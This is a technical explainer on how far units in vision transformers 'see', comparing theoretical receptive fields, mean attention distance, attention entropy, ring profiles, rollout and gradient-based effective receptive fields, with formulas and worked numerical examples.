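# Effective receptive fields and attention distance in vision transformer layers

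## What is a receptive field, and why is it unclear in a vision transformer?

The receptive field of a unit in a neural network is the part of the input that can affect the unit's value. The term comes from neuroscience. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, trace it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who suggested that early stages of the visual cortex detect local features and later stages combine them into more complex patterns. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s, are built this way, and their receptive fields are easy to calculate by hand.

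*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied vision transformers to image recognition at large scale. These networks cut an image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other patch in every layer. The architecture therefore does not limit how far a unit reaches, and researchers have to take measurements on the trained network to learn how much of the image a unit uses. Their several methods answer different questions and sometimes give different answers.

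### Receptive fields in convolutional networks

A convolutional layer computes each unit from a small square of the layer below, often 3×3 positions, and uses the same grid of weights (the kernel) at every position. With a 3×3 kernel, a first-layer unit depends on 3×3 pixels. A second-layer unit depends on 3×3 first-layer units, whose squares overlap, so it covers 5×5 pixels. Each further layer adds one pixel on every side, so after $n$ layers the receptive field is $2n+1$ pixels wide. Spanning an image 224 pixels wide would take 112 layers.

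Real networks get there sooner. They move the kernel in steps of more than one position (the step is the stride), or they insert pooling layers, which replace a small block of values by its maximum or average. Either way the grid gets coarser, neighbouring units stand further apart in the image, and every later kernel covers more pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width for any single chain of $L$ layers with kernel widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

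$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

With 3×3 kernels and stride 1 throughout, every layer adds 2 pixels and the formula reduces to $2n+1$. Pooling makes the receptive field much wider. In VGG-16, a classification network from 2014, the 13 convolutional layers, all 3×3, would by themselves give a width of 27 pixels. But the network also has five 2×2 pooling layers with stride 2, so each convolution adds 2 pixels in the first block, 4 in the second, and then 8, 16 and 32 in the last three. The total width is 212 pixels. For ResNet-50, a deeper network, Araujo and colleagues report 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

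All these figures are theoretical receptive fields, which include every pixel that the network's wiring allows to affect the unit. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) pointed out that these pixels do not affect the unit equally. In two stacked 3×3 layers, for example, the central pixel of the 5×5 field has nine paths to the output, while a corner pixel has one. Luo, Li and colleagues called the region whose pixels have a non-negligible impact the effective receptive field (ERF), and showed that it fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

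### The parts of a vision transformer

A 224×224-pixel image divided into 16×16-pixel patches gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. The result is a patch token, a vector that represents the patch and is updated by every later layer. In ViT-Base, the 12-layer model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a token also has 768 entries.

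The network adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector specific to that token's place in the sequence. Attention by itself does not take order into account, and at the start of training the position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left the position embeddings out, accuracy on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) fell surprisingly little, from 64.2 to 61.4 per cent in a test with five labelled examples per class. The network also puts a CLS token at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The CLS token has no place in the image, and the classifier reads its final state.

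Each layer then has two steps, of which only the first, self-attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

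Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the sum runs over all 197 tokens. This function, the softmax, turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new information for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

If all 197 scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/197, about 0.005. If one score exceeds the others by 4, its token gets 0.22 and each of the rest gets 0.004. If it exceeds them by 10, its token gets 0.99 and each of the rest gets less than 0.0001. The layer can therefore almost ignore a patch, though in exact arithmetic no weight is zero.

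A layer runs several of these operations in parallel. Each is an attention head with its own query, key and value matrices, and hence its own 197×197 table of weights. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so a single image produces 144 such tables. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, mixes them with one more learned matrix, and adds the result to the tokens it started from. This addition is the residual connection: a token keeps its old content and receives an update on top. In the second step a small two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately, again with a residual connection around it. Writing $z$ for the tokens, MSA for multi-head self-attention and LN for a normalisation that rescales each token, one whole layer is

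$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

### The theoretical receptive field after one layer

Before the first attention step, a patch token depends only on its own 16×16 pixels. After that step, it depends on all 224×224 pixels, because every attention weight is positive. The receptive field is therefore as large in layer 1 as in layer 12, for every head and token. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, a 2025 paper on what attention can represent, notes that a single 3×3 convolutional layer cannot detect patterns larger than 3×3, whereas a single attention layer can relate any set of positions.

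*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead confines attention to windows of 7×7 patches, mainly to save computation. Its patches are only 4 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image yields 3,136 of them, and global attention would need 9.8 million attention weights per head in the first layer. Dividing the patches into 64 windows reduces this to about 154,000. A first-layer window is 28 pixels wide. The next layer shifts the window grid by three patches, so a new window overlaps four old ones and a token can draw on a region 56 pixels wide. Between stages, the network also merges each 2×2 block of tokens into one, which doubles the width of a window in pixels.

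The table compares theoretical receptive fields, in pixels, for a 224-pixel image. The column for Swin-T, the smallest Swin model, comes from tracing the windows back from a token near the centre.

| Layer | 3×3 convolutions, stride 1 | Swin-T | Plain vision transformer, 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 28 | 224 |
| 2 | 5 | 56 | 224 |
| 3 | 7 | 112 | 224 |
| 4 | 9 | 168 | 224 |
| 5 | 11 | 196 | 224 |
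| 6 | 13 | 224 | 224 |
| 12 | 25 | 224 | 224 |

In the first two designs, the theoretical field distinguishes early layers from later ones, at least until it covers the image, but in the plain vision transformer it is the same at every layer. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion for transformers in general in *DeciMamba*, a paper on a rival family of sequence models. They write that the theoretical field is maximal, which makes the term "ambiguous".

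Training affects the size of receptive fields in a way that the wiring cannot explain. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, a 2026 paper, compares trained and untrained copies of one vision transformer. It computes how strongly each input pixel affects a central group of units in each layer, and takes the spread of that influence as the size of the receptive field. This size grew from layer to layer in the trained networks but hardly changed in the untrained ones, even though their theoretical receptive fields were identical.

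A network that can use the whole image may still rely heavily on one part of it. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which introduces a new image network, compares it with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with ordinary global attention. Averaged over 50,000 images, the influence on DeiT-S's central features was concentrated around the centre. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) describes the same model's field as global but centralised, and *LBMamba* (2025) describes it simply as "global". These descriptions all come from looking at heat maps, and there is no agreed threshold for what counts as global, so the difference in wording is not very important. The uneven influence matters more, and a theoretical receptive field cannot represent it.

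### Three questions behind "how far does it see?"

Asking how far a unit in a vision transformer "sees" runs together three questions, each with its own measure.

When a head updates a patch token, it may draw on patches close by or on the far side of the image. Mean attention distance (MAD) is the average distance between a query patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call attention distance "analogous to receptive field size in CNNs" (convolutional neural networks). The analogy is loose because attention weights connect tokens to other tokens within one layer, while a receptive field connects a unit to pixels.

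Luo and colleagues use the effective receptive field to measure how much each input pixel affects a unit's output. They take the derivative of the unit's value with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the unit is to a small change in that pixel, and average over many inputs. In convolutional networks, the result is roughly a Gaussian around the centre. In a vision transformer, the derivative accounts for everything between the pixel and the unit, including the values, the MLPs and the residual connections, none of which appear in the attention weights.

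A token in layer 5 already contains information from many patches, so attending to it means attending indirectly to all of them. To estimate how tokens mix over several layers, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The method adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix to account for the residual connection, then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. The result estimates how much of each input token reaches each later token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" to mean what the rollout matrix encodes, and states that this need not match how the network's internal vectors evolve.

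A head's attention distance can be short even when its output depends on distant pixels. Suppose that in layer 1 of a model with a 14×14 patch grid, the token in column 13 attends mostly to the patch in column 1 of the same row, 192 pixels away. In layer 2, the token in column 14 attends mostly to its neighbour in column 13. The attention distance in layer 2 is about 16 pixels, so the head is local by that measure. But changing pixels at the far left of the image can now change the token at the far right, and rollout over the two layers also connects them.

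Abnar and Zuidema found signs of the same problem in a small six-layer language model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the words of a sentence one at a time to see which mattered for the prediction, and compared the result with the attention weights of the CLS token. The rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, but in layers 2 to 6 it was between −0.11 and 0.29 and varied widely from sentence to sentence. Mixing works the same way in images as in sentences, so this result is a good reason not to read the attention of a late layer as a map of the input.

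*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) addresses two of the questions separately for vision transformers, with one analysis of attention distances and another of gradient-based receptive fields.

### What "effective receptive field" means in different papers

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Le and Borji define the effective receptive field as the area of the original image that "can possibly influence the activation of a neuron". This is the theoretical receptive field under another name, and they calculate it from filter sizes and strides. For part of a network that estimates human poses, they get 400 pixels. They use "receptive field" only for the patch of the previous layer that a unit connects to. They also note that people in computer vision confuse the two terms.

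Newer papers also make the distinction less clear. *LBMamba* cites Luo and colleagues but describes the ERF as the region that "contributes to the activation" of a unit. Read literally, that includes pixels that contribute almost nothing, so the ERF of a unit in a plain vision transformer would be the entire image. Ben-Kish and colleagues go further and treat both attention distance and gradients as ways to measure the ERF.

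The most reliable way to tell what a paper means by "effective receptive field" (ERF) is to check how the number was computed. A number computed only from kernel sizes, strides and windows is a theoretical receptive field, even if the paper calls it effective. Computing an ERF in the sense of Luo and colleagues requires actual weights, input images and a gradient. A result computed from attention weights alone is an attention distance or a rollout, and it does not show which pixels change the output.

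## How far does a single attention head look?

Calculating mean attention distance (MAD) requires only one head's attention weights and the patch positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the calculation in a sentence. The definition below follows Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), who write it out step by step in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*.

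### From attention weights to a distance

Take one head's table of attention weights for one image. The calculation drops the row and the column of the CLS token, which has no position to measure a distance from. The rows that remain add up to less than 1, because each patch gave some of its attention to CLS. Dividing every row by its own sum repairs this:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{m} A_{im}}$$

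Here $i$, $j$ and $m$ run over the patches only. If $p_i$ is the row and column of patch $i$ and $N$ is the number of patches, then

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

The inner sum is the attention-weighted average distance from one query patch to the patches it attends to, including itself at distance zero. The outer sum averages this over all queries. Averaging again over many images (Santiago Toledo and Martínez use 5,000) gives one number per head.

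Renormalising the rows after excluding CLS can change the average distance considerably. Suppose a query gives 60 per cent of its attention to CLS and 40 per cent to a patch five columns away. Its average distance is 5 patches with renormalisation and 2 without. The larger figure makes more sense as a distance, but renormalising gives full weight to queries that hardly attend to other patches.

Excluding CLS and renormalising the remaining attention can inflate the mean attention distance (MAD) of heads in trained networks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, examined a 12-layer model with a 14×14 grid and found heads in which each patch attends to the patch directly below it, except for the 14 patches in the bottom row, which attend to CLS. Such a head should have a MAD of 1 patch. But suppose each patch in the bottom row gives 95 per cent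 of its attention to CLS and spreads the other 5 per cent evenly over the image. Renormalisation scales that 5 per cent up to a full row of uniform attention, with an average distance of 8.7 patches, and the head's MAD rises to 1.55 patches.

Leaving out CLS can also exclude the attention weights that matter to the prediction. Li and colleagues set parts of individual attention tables to zero and recorded how the prediction changed. For one first-layer head, on a photograph of a macaw, the part that mattered was CLS's attention to itself. The head still has a MAD value, but that value is computed entirely from weights that had little effect on the prediction.

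### Pixels, patches or a fraction of the diagonal

The formula gives a distance in patches. Multiplying by the patch width converts it to pixels, the unit that Dosovitskiy et al. and Raghu et al. use. Santiago Toledo and Martínez instead divide by the longest distance on the grid, between opposite corner patches. That distance is $\sqrt{2}(G-1)$ on a grid $G$ patches wide, so their values lie between 0 and 1.

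Measuring attention distance in patches makes it easy to see whether a head attends only to immediate neighbours. Pixels allow comparison between models with different patch sizes, as long as the images are the same size. Fractions of the diagonal allow comparison between images of different sizes, but only if the patch grid is the same. Santiago Toledo and Martínez use them this way, since all their models have an 8×8 grid of patches. A head that always attends to an adjacent patch has a MAD of 0.10 on that grid, but 0.05 on a 14×14 grid.

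### What uniform attention would give

These numbers mean little unless they are compared with those for a head with no spatial preference, which gives every patch the same weight.

Suppose a head on a 3×3 grid gives every patch a weight of 1/9. From the centre, one patch (the centre itself) is at distance 0, four are at distance 1 and four are at distance √2, or about 1.41, so the average is 9.66/9 = 1.07 patches. From a corner, the nine distances are 0, 1, 1, 1.41, 2, 2, 2.24, 2.24 and 2.83, which average 1.63. From the middle of a side, the average is 1.37. Averaging over the four corners, the four sides and the centre gives a mean attention distance (MAD) of 1.45 patches.

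The same sum for grids in actual use gives the following values.

| Grid | Patch width (pixels) | Image width (pixels) | Uniform MAD in patches | In pixels | As a fraction of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 32 | 224 | 3.6 | 116 | 0.425 |
| 8×8 | 4 | 32 | 4.1 | 17 | 0.418 |
| 14×14 | 16 | 224 | 7.3 | 116 | 0.396 |
| 16×16 | 14 | 224 | 8.3 | 117 | 0.392 |

For a 224-pixel image, the uniform-attention baseline is about 116 pixels, roughly half the image width, whatever the patch size. The baseline grows with image size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually fine-tune their models on 384-pixel images, where uniform attention over 16-pixel patches gives 200 pixels. A head's attention distance could therefore rise from 116 to 200 pixels between the two settings without any change in its behaviour.

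Calling a head "global" therefore requires comparing its MAD with this baseline. With 224-pixel images, a head whose attention did not depend on position would have a MAD near 116 pixels. A head at 80 pixels attends five 16-pixel patches away on average, but still gives more weight to nearby patches. Only a head well above 116 pixels gives more weight to distant ones. On a 14×14 grid, the maximum MAD is 14.3 patches, which would occur if every query attended only to the corner farthest from it. This is 0.78 of the diagonal, because only a corner patch has another patch a full diagonal away.

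The baseline also depends on where the query is. On the 14×14 grid, uniform attention gives a mean distance of 5.4 patches for a query at the centre and 10.1 for one in a corner. Averaging over all queries hides this difference, so comparing queries in different parts of the image requires a separate baseline for each position.

Some published conclusions rest on attention distances and would be stronger with this check. In *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation*, Riaz and Smeaton (2025) tested BEIT, a vision transformer trained on images with some patches masked out, on pictures partly covered by grids. They conclude from its attention distances that BEIT depends on global features, and that this correlates with its resilience. But a long distance could come from heads that attend to useful distant patches or from heads with no spatial preference, and these would explain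 resilience differently.

### Different heads with the same distance

An average can hide a great deal, and MAD averages over keys, queries and images. Consider four invented heads on a 14×14 grid:

- The split head gives half of each query's attention to the query's own patch and half to the corner farthest from it.
- The middle-distance head gives half to the patch seven columns away in the same row and half to the patch seven rows away in the same column. (On a grid 14 wide, every patch has exactly one of each.)
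- The uniform head gives every patch the same weight.
- The border head sends all attention, from every query, to one patch in the middle of the top row.

| Head | MAD (patches) | Normalised entropy | Rings that get attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 7.1 | 0.13 | 0 and 7 to 13 |
| Middle-distance | 7.0 | 0.13 | 7 only |
| Uniform | 7.3 | 1 | all, equally per patch |
| Border | 7.9 | 0 | all, unequally |

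Mean attention distance (MAD) is nearly the same for the split, middle-distance and uniform heads, even though the split head never attends to anything 1 to 6 patches away and the middle-distance head attends only to patches at its chosen distance.

MAD is more misleading for the border head than for the other three. Every query copies from the same 16×16-pixel patch, so the head draws on only a tiny part of the image, yet its MAD is slightly above the uniform baseline. The value also depends on where the shared patch is: it would be 5.4 patches for a patch at the centre and 10.1 for one in a corner, although the head would be doing the same thing in both cases.

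Li and colleagues found a milder version of this behaviour in real heads, mostly in the higher layers. Many queries attend to the same few patches, which usually show something important for the class, such as a cat's face. For such a head, a change in MAD between images may only reflect a difference in where the face appears.

### Entropy, rings and non-locality

Attention entropy measures how concentrated the weights are, without regard to distance. Santiago Toledo and Martínez compute it for each query, average over queries and divide by its largest possible value:

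$$H = -\frac{1}{N\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde A_{ij}\ln \tilde A_{ij}$$

The result is 0 if each query attends to a single patch and 1 if attention is uniform. Raising $N$ to the power $H$ gives the number of equally weighted patches that would have the same entropy. With 196 patches, an entropy of 0.13 corresponds to 2 patches and an entropy of 0.5 to 14. Entropy distinguishes the uniform head from the border head, but not the split head from the middle-distance head, since both use two patches per query.

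In one of the small models that Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained, a first-layer head has a MAD of 0.008 and an entropy of 0.047. At least 92 per cent of its attention must stay on the query's own patch. The nearest other patch on an 8×8 grid is 0.10 of the diagonal away, so an average distance of 0.008 leaves at most 8 per cent for all other patches combined. The entropy is consistent with this, since it corresponds to about 1.2 patches. The head's attention is therefore narrower than their description of it as concentrating on "a few immediately adjacent patches".

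A head in which all patches attend to themselves moves almost no information between positions, but it can still affect the model's prediction. Li and colleagues found such a head in the first layer. When they removed it, "macaw" was no longer among the model's five most likely classes for their test photograph of a macaw.

Averaging attention tables over images before computing entropy can make a focused head look spread out. If a head attends to a single patch in every image, but to a different patch each time, its entropy is 0 for each image, while the averaged table has a high entropy. MAD doesn't have this problem because it is linear in the attention weights, so the order of averaging doesn't change the result. Santiago Toledo and Martínez avoid the problem by computing entropy for each image and then averaging the values.

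Li and colleagues go back to distance but keep more of the detail. They complain that MAD "averages out many spatial details" and replace it with a list of values, one for each ring of patches around the query. Ring 0 is the query's own patch, ring 1 consists of the patches that touch it, including diagonally, and so on outwards. If $R_k(i)$ is ring $k$ around query $i$, with $|R_k(i)|$ patches in it, the value for the ring is

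$$s_k = \operatorname{mean}_i\left(\frac{1}{|R_k(i)|}\sum_{j\in R_k(i)} A_{ij}\right)$$

where the mean covers only those queries that have a ring $k$ inside the image. A 14×14 grid gives 14 values, from ring 0 to ring 13. This profile does separate the split head from the middle-distance head.

Each $s_k$ is attention per patch, not the ring's share of the total. Suppose that, for a query away from the border, a head gives half its attention to the query's own patch and divides the other half evenly among the eight neighbours. Then $s_0$ is 0.5 and $s_1$ is 0.0625, although both rings hold half the attention. Measuring attention per patch corrects for ring size. Outer rings usually contain more patches, so under uniform attention the ring totals would differ, while the per-patch values would all be equal.

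Li and colleagues also compute an entropy from the ring profile, and it differs from the attention entropy above. A head that divides its attention evenly among all eight neighbours puts everything into ring 1, so its ring entropy is 0, but its attention entropy, for 196 patches, is 0.39. The ring profile can also hide the fact that each query attends to a single patch. The border head's shared patch lies in different rings for different queries, so the averaged profile spreads over all 14 rings, although the head's attention entropy is 0.

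Diko, Avola and colleagues (2024) use another statistic, the non-locality metric, to compare their model, *ReViT*, with a standard vision transformer. The metric comes from earlier work by d'Ascoli and colleagues on vision transformers with a built-in bias towards convolution. *ReViT* passes attention information from each layer to the next to stop deep layers from becoming too global, and Diko and colleagues report that it keeps more local information than the standard model.

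Non-locality is useful for comparing whole networks, as here. Like MAD, it measures spatial reach, so it does not replace entropy or a ring profile for describing what one head does. Averaging any score over a layer's heads also hides how much the heads differ. For example, six heads with an attention distance of 1 patch and six with 13 patches average 7, the same as twelve heads at 7. All these statistics ignore the value vectors and the residual connections.

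### The first profiles

Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the first profile of a large vision transformer in 2020, and their main finding was the mixture of heads. They computed every head's attention distance for 128 images, each 224 pixels wide, and plotted one dot per head against layer depth. The model had 16 heads per layer.

In the lowest layers, attention distance differed greatly between heads. Some attended to most of the image, while others stayed at or near the query patch. Distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that distance increases "for all heads". This can only refer to the whole range of values, since the third head of one layer has no particular connection to the third head of the next.

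Dosovitskiy and colleagues made the same plot for a hybrid model, in which a convolutional network (a ResNet) processes the image first and the transformer receives its output instead of raw patches. They found that strongly local heads were less pronounced in the hybrid. They suggest that the plain model's local heads may serve a similar function to early convolutional layers, which would make such heads less necessary when the transformer follows a ResNet.

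That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the hybrid's tokens also differ from the start. Each token already summarises a region of the image wider than its own grid cell, because the convolutions have mixed in its surroundings. A head with an attention distance of zero therefore draws on more of the image in the hybrid than in the plain model, and the two models' distances are not strictly comparable.

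Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2021 with 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. Their main profiles are of models pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million labelled images. They plotted the heads of the two lowest and two highest layers in order of increasing distance. The low layers again contained both local and global heads, while all heads in the high layers were global. ViT-H/14, a 32-layer model with 14-pixel patches, showed the same pattern. Whether local heads appear depends partly on the training data.

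Dosovitskiy and colleagues cover every layer but use few images. Raghu and colleagues use about forty times as many, but their plots leave out the middle of the network, so they cannot show whether the local heads disappear gradually or all at once. Neither method description mentions the CLS token or a comparison with uniform attention. These omissions matter little for the contrast between local and global heads in the low layers, which is large, but they matter more for the claim that the high layers are global, because judging that claim requires a standard for "global".

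Li and colleagues computed ring profiles on 1,000 ImageNet images from 20 classes, the 10 that the model predicted best and the 10 it predicted worst. In the lower layers, some heads concentrated on rings 0 and 1, while others spread their attention evenly over all rings. In the higher layers, all heads spread their attention evenly, and three other pretrained models showed the same pattern. So the long attention distances in high layers come from heads with little preference for any ring, near or far. These heads can still be selective about content. In the individual attention tables, Li and colleagues found some high-layer heads whose queries converged on the object in the picture, and others in which the patches of one object attended to each other.

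## Which input pixels affect a token's output?

Luo and colleagues compute the derivatives used to measure the effective receptive field (ERF) with backpropagation, which normally carries the prediction error back through a network during training. They replace the error with a 1 at the unit of interest and a 0 at every other output, so they need no labels, and then run backpropagation to the input pixels. The value at each pixel is the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel.

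### Why stacked convolutions give a bell curve

In a stack of convolutions without nonlinear functions, the derivative depends only on the weights and can be worked out by hand. For a single row of pixels and kernels of width 3 whose weights are all 1/3, three positions one layer below the output unit have a derivative of 1/3. Two layers below, each of those derivatives is spread over three positions, and the overlapping shares add up to 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Three layers below, the derivatives are 1/27, 3/27, 6/27, 7/27, 6/27, 3/27 and 1/27.

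These numbers are also the probabilities of a random walk in which each step goes one pixel left, stays put or goes one pixel right, with equal chances. After $n$ steps, the probability of being at a given offset equals the derivative at that offset after $n$ layers. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the variances of the steps. For a uniform kernel of width $k$, one step has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, so the standard deviation after $n$ layers is

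$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

A uniform square kernel is the product of a horizontal and a vertical kernel, so in two dimensions the field is a round Gaussian with this standard deviation in each direction. For width-3 kernels, $\sigma = \sqrt{2n/3}$.

| Layers | Theoretical width (pixels) | Standard deviation (pixels) | Two standard deviations each way (pixels) | Share of theoretical width |
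|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 80 | 161 | 7.3 | 29.2 | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical receptive field almost four times as wide, but the effective field only twice as wide. The effective field covers about 13 per cent of the theoretical field's area at 20 layers and 3 per cent at 80.

Real kernels have unequal weights, many of them negative. If the weights are drawn at random around zero, positive and negative values cancel, and the average derivative is zero at every pixel. Luo and colleagues therefore track the derivative's variance, which spreads from layer to layer exactly as the derivative does with uniform kernels. In a random 20-layer network, the standard deviation of 3.7 pixels describes the spread of the squared derivative. The typical size of the derivative is the square root of that, so it falls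 off more slowly, with a standard deviation of 5.2 pixels.

Simulations agreed well with the theory. Averaged over 20 runs, the measured size of the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, compared with the predicted 0.5. Trained networks differ more from the theory. One network that labels street scenes has a theoretical field of 505 pixels, but its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterwards.

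Luo and colleagues also report that residual connections (also called skip connections) make effective fields smaller. The random walk explains why. Suppose each layer outputs the average of its input and a uniform convolution of that input. Half of the probability then stays in place at each step, which halves the variance per step and reduces the standard deviation at 20 layers from 3.7 to 2.6 pixels. A vision transformer has two residual connections in every layer, so its effective fields should also have a strong centre.

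### The recipe for a transformer

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, adapted the method to patch tokens. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run an image through the network and take the token of the central patch from the final output, after the last normalisation.
2. Average the token's $D$ features to get a single number, $Y$.
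3. Backpropagate from $Y$ to find its derivative with respect to every colour value of every pixel.
4. Average the derivatives over the colour channels, which leaves one signed number per pixel.
5. Set negative numbers to zero. This function is called ReLU.
6. Repeat for many images and average the resulting maps.

In one formula, with $C$ colour channels and a set $S$ of images, the map is

$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_c}\right)$$

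Maps are averaged over images because a single image's map depends heavily on what the image shows. Starting from an earlier layer's output gives a map for that layer, and a series of these maps gives the network's spatial profile.

Both averages in the formula can hide a pixel's influence. For example, if a token's value rises with a pixel's red value and falls equally with its green value, the colour average is zero even though the pixel affects the token.

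Because $Y$ averages the features, its derivative in an untrained network is normally zero at every pixel, apart from rounding errors. The last normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's features, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each feature by its own learned factor. After the subtraction, the features add up to zero for every image, so $Y$ depends on the image only if the learned factors differ from one another. In an untrained network these factors normally all start at 1, which makes $Y$ constant. For an untrained transformer, it would be safer to backpropagate from individual features and combine the results afterwards.

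### Signed, absolute or squared gradients

ReLU, absolute values and squares all stop positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, but each gives a different map. The table applies them to three invented pixels in four images.

| Pixel | Derivative in each image | Plain mean | Mean after ReLU | Mean absolute value | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
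| C | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In every image, pixel C changes the token as much as pixel A does, but ReLU removes pixel C from the map. Kim and colleagues describe this as ignoring "negative importance". That makes sense for a class score, where a negative derivative is evidence against the class. A negative derivative of the average of a token's features has no such meaning. If $Y$ were multiplied by −1, ReLU would show pixel C and hide pixel A. Using absolute values avoids this problem. When both signs are equally common at every pixel, the ReLU map has the same shape as the absolute-value map but is half as strong.

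A map of squared gradients looks more local than a map of absolute gradients from the same network, because squaring shrinks small values relative to the peak. A pixel with a tenth of the peak gradient has a hundredth of the peak after squaring, and the standard deviation of a Gaussian map falls from 10 pixels to 7.1.

Averaging over more images mainly makes the map smoother. Random variation in the average falls with the square root of the number of images, to an eighth of its single-image size with 64 images and to about 1/220 with 50,000. A faint background remains however many images are used. If a distant pixel's derivative is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, its mean absolute value settles at about $0.8s$. This background is real influence, since the pixel affects the token in each image, but the direction of the effect varies from image to image.

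### One attention layer with a residual connection

A single attention layer already produces both a strong centre and a faint background. Take one head, leave out the normalisation and the CLS token, and combine the value matrix and the output matrix into one matrix $W$. The new token is

$$z'_i = z_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,W z_j$$

With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of token $i$ after the layer with respect to token $j$ before it is

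$$\frac{\partial z'_i}{\partial z_j} = \delta_{ij}\,I + A_{ij}\,W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. A table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian. The residual connection contributes the first term, which exists only for the token's own patch. With several heads, the second term becomes a sum over heads, each with its own weights and its own matrix.

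Now suppose attention is uniform over 196 patches and $W$ is also the identity, so values pass through unchanged. The derivative is 1 + 1/196 for the token's own patch and 1/196 for every other patch. The token's own patch outweighs any other single patch by 197 to 1, but the other 195 together account for 195/392 of the total, or 49.7 per cent.

The split depends on the gain. The other tokens contribute 33 per cent if $W$ halves the values and 66 per cent if it doubles them. The attention table is the same in all three cases, with a mean attention distance of 7.3 patches, so attention distance does not measure how much of a token's content comes from other tokens.

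Holding the weights fixed leaves out one effect. Changing patch $j$ also changes its key, and so changes how much attention it receives. If $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax, the full derivative for a patch other than $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial z'_i}{\partial z_j} = A_{ij}\left[W + \Big(Wz_j - \sum_m A_{im}Wz_m\Big)\left(\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial z_j}\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

The extra term is large when the patch's value differs a lot from the head's output, which is the attention-weighted average of all the patches' values. Backpropagation includes this term automatically. Since the whole expression is multiplied by $A_{ij}$, a patch that gets almost no attention has a derivative near zero through that head.

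### Turning a map into a number

The uniform-attention layer is a good test for summary statistics because its map is simple. The table assumes that patches are 16 pixels wide, the token is next to the centre of the 14×14 grid, and each patch's influence is located at the patch's centre.

| Statistic | Value for the uniform-attention layer |
|---|---|
| Share of influence from outside the token's own patch | 49.7% |
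| Average distance, weighted by influence | 2.7 patches (43 pixels) |
| Standard deviation along one axis, around the token | 2.9 patches (46 pixels) |
| Smallest area containing 95% of the influence | 177 of 196 patches |
| Square root of the area above 1% of the peak | 16 pixels |
| Square root of the area above 0.5% of the peak | 224 pixels |

The last two rows describe the same map with slightly different thresholds. Every patch except the token's own is at 0.51 per cent of the peak, so a 1 per cent threshold gives a field of one patch and a 0.5 per cent threshold gives the whole image.

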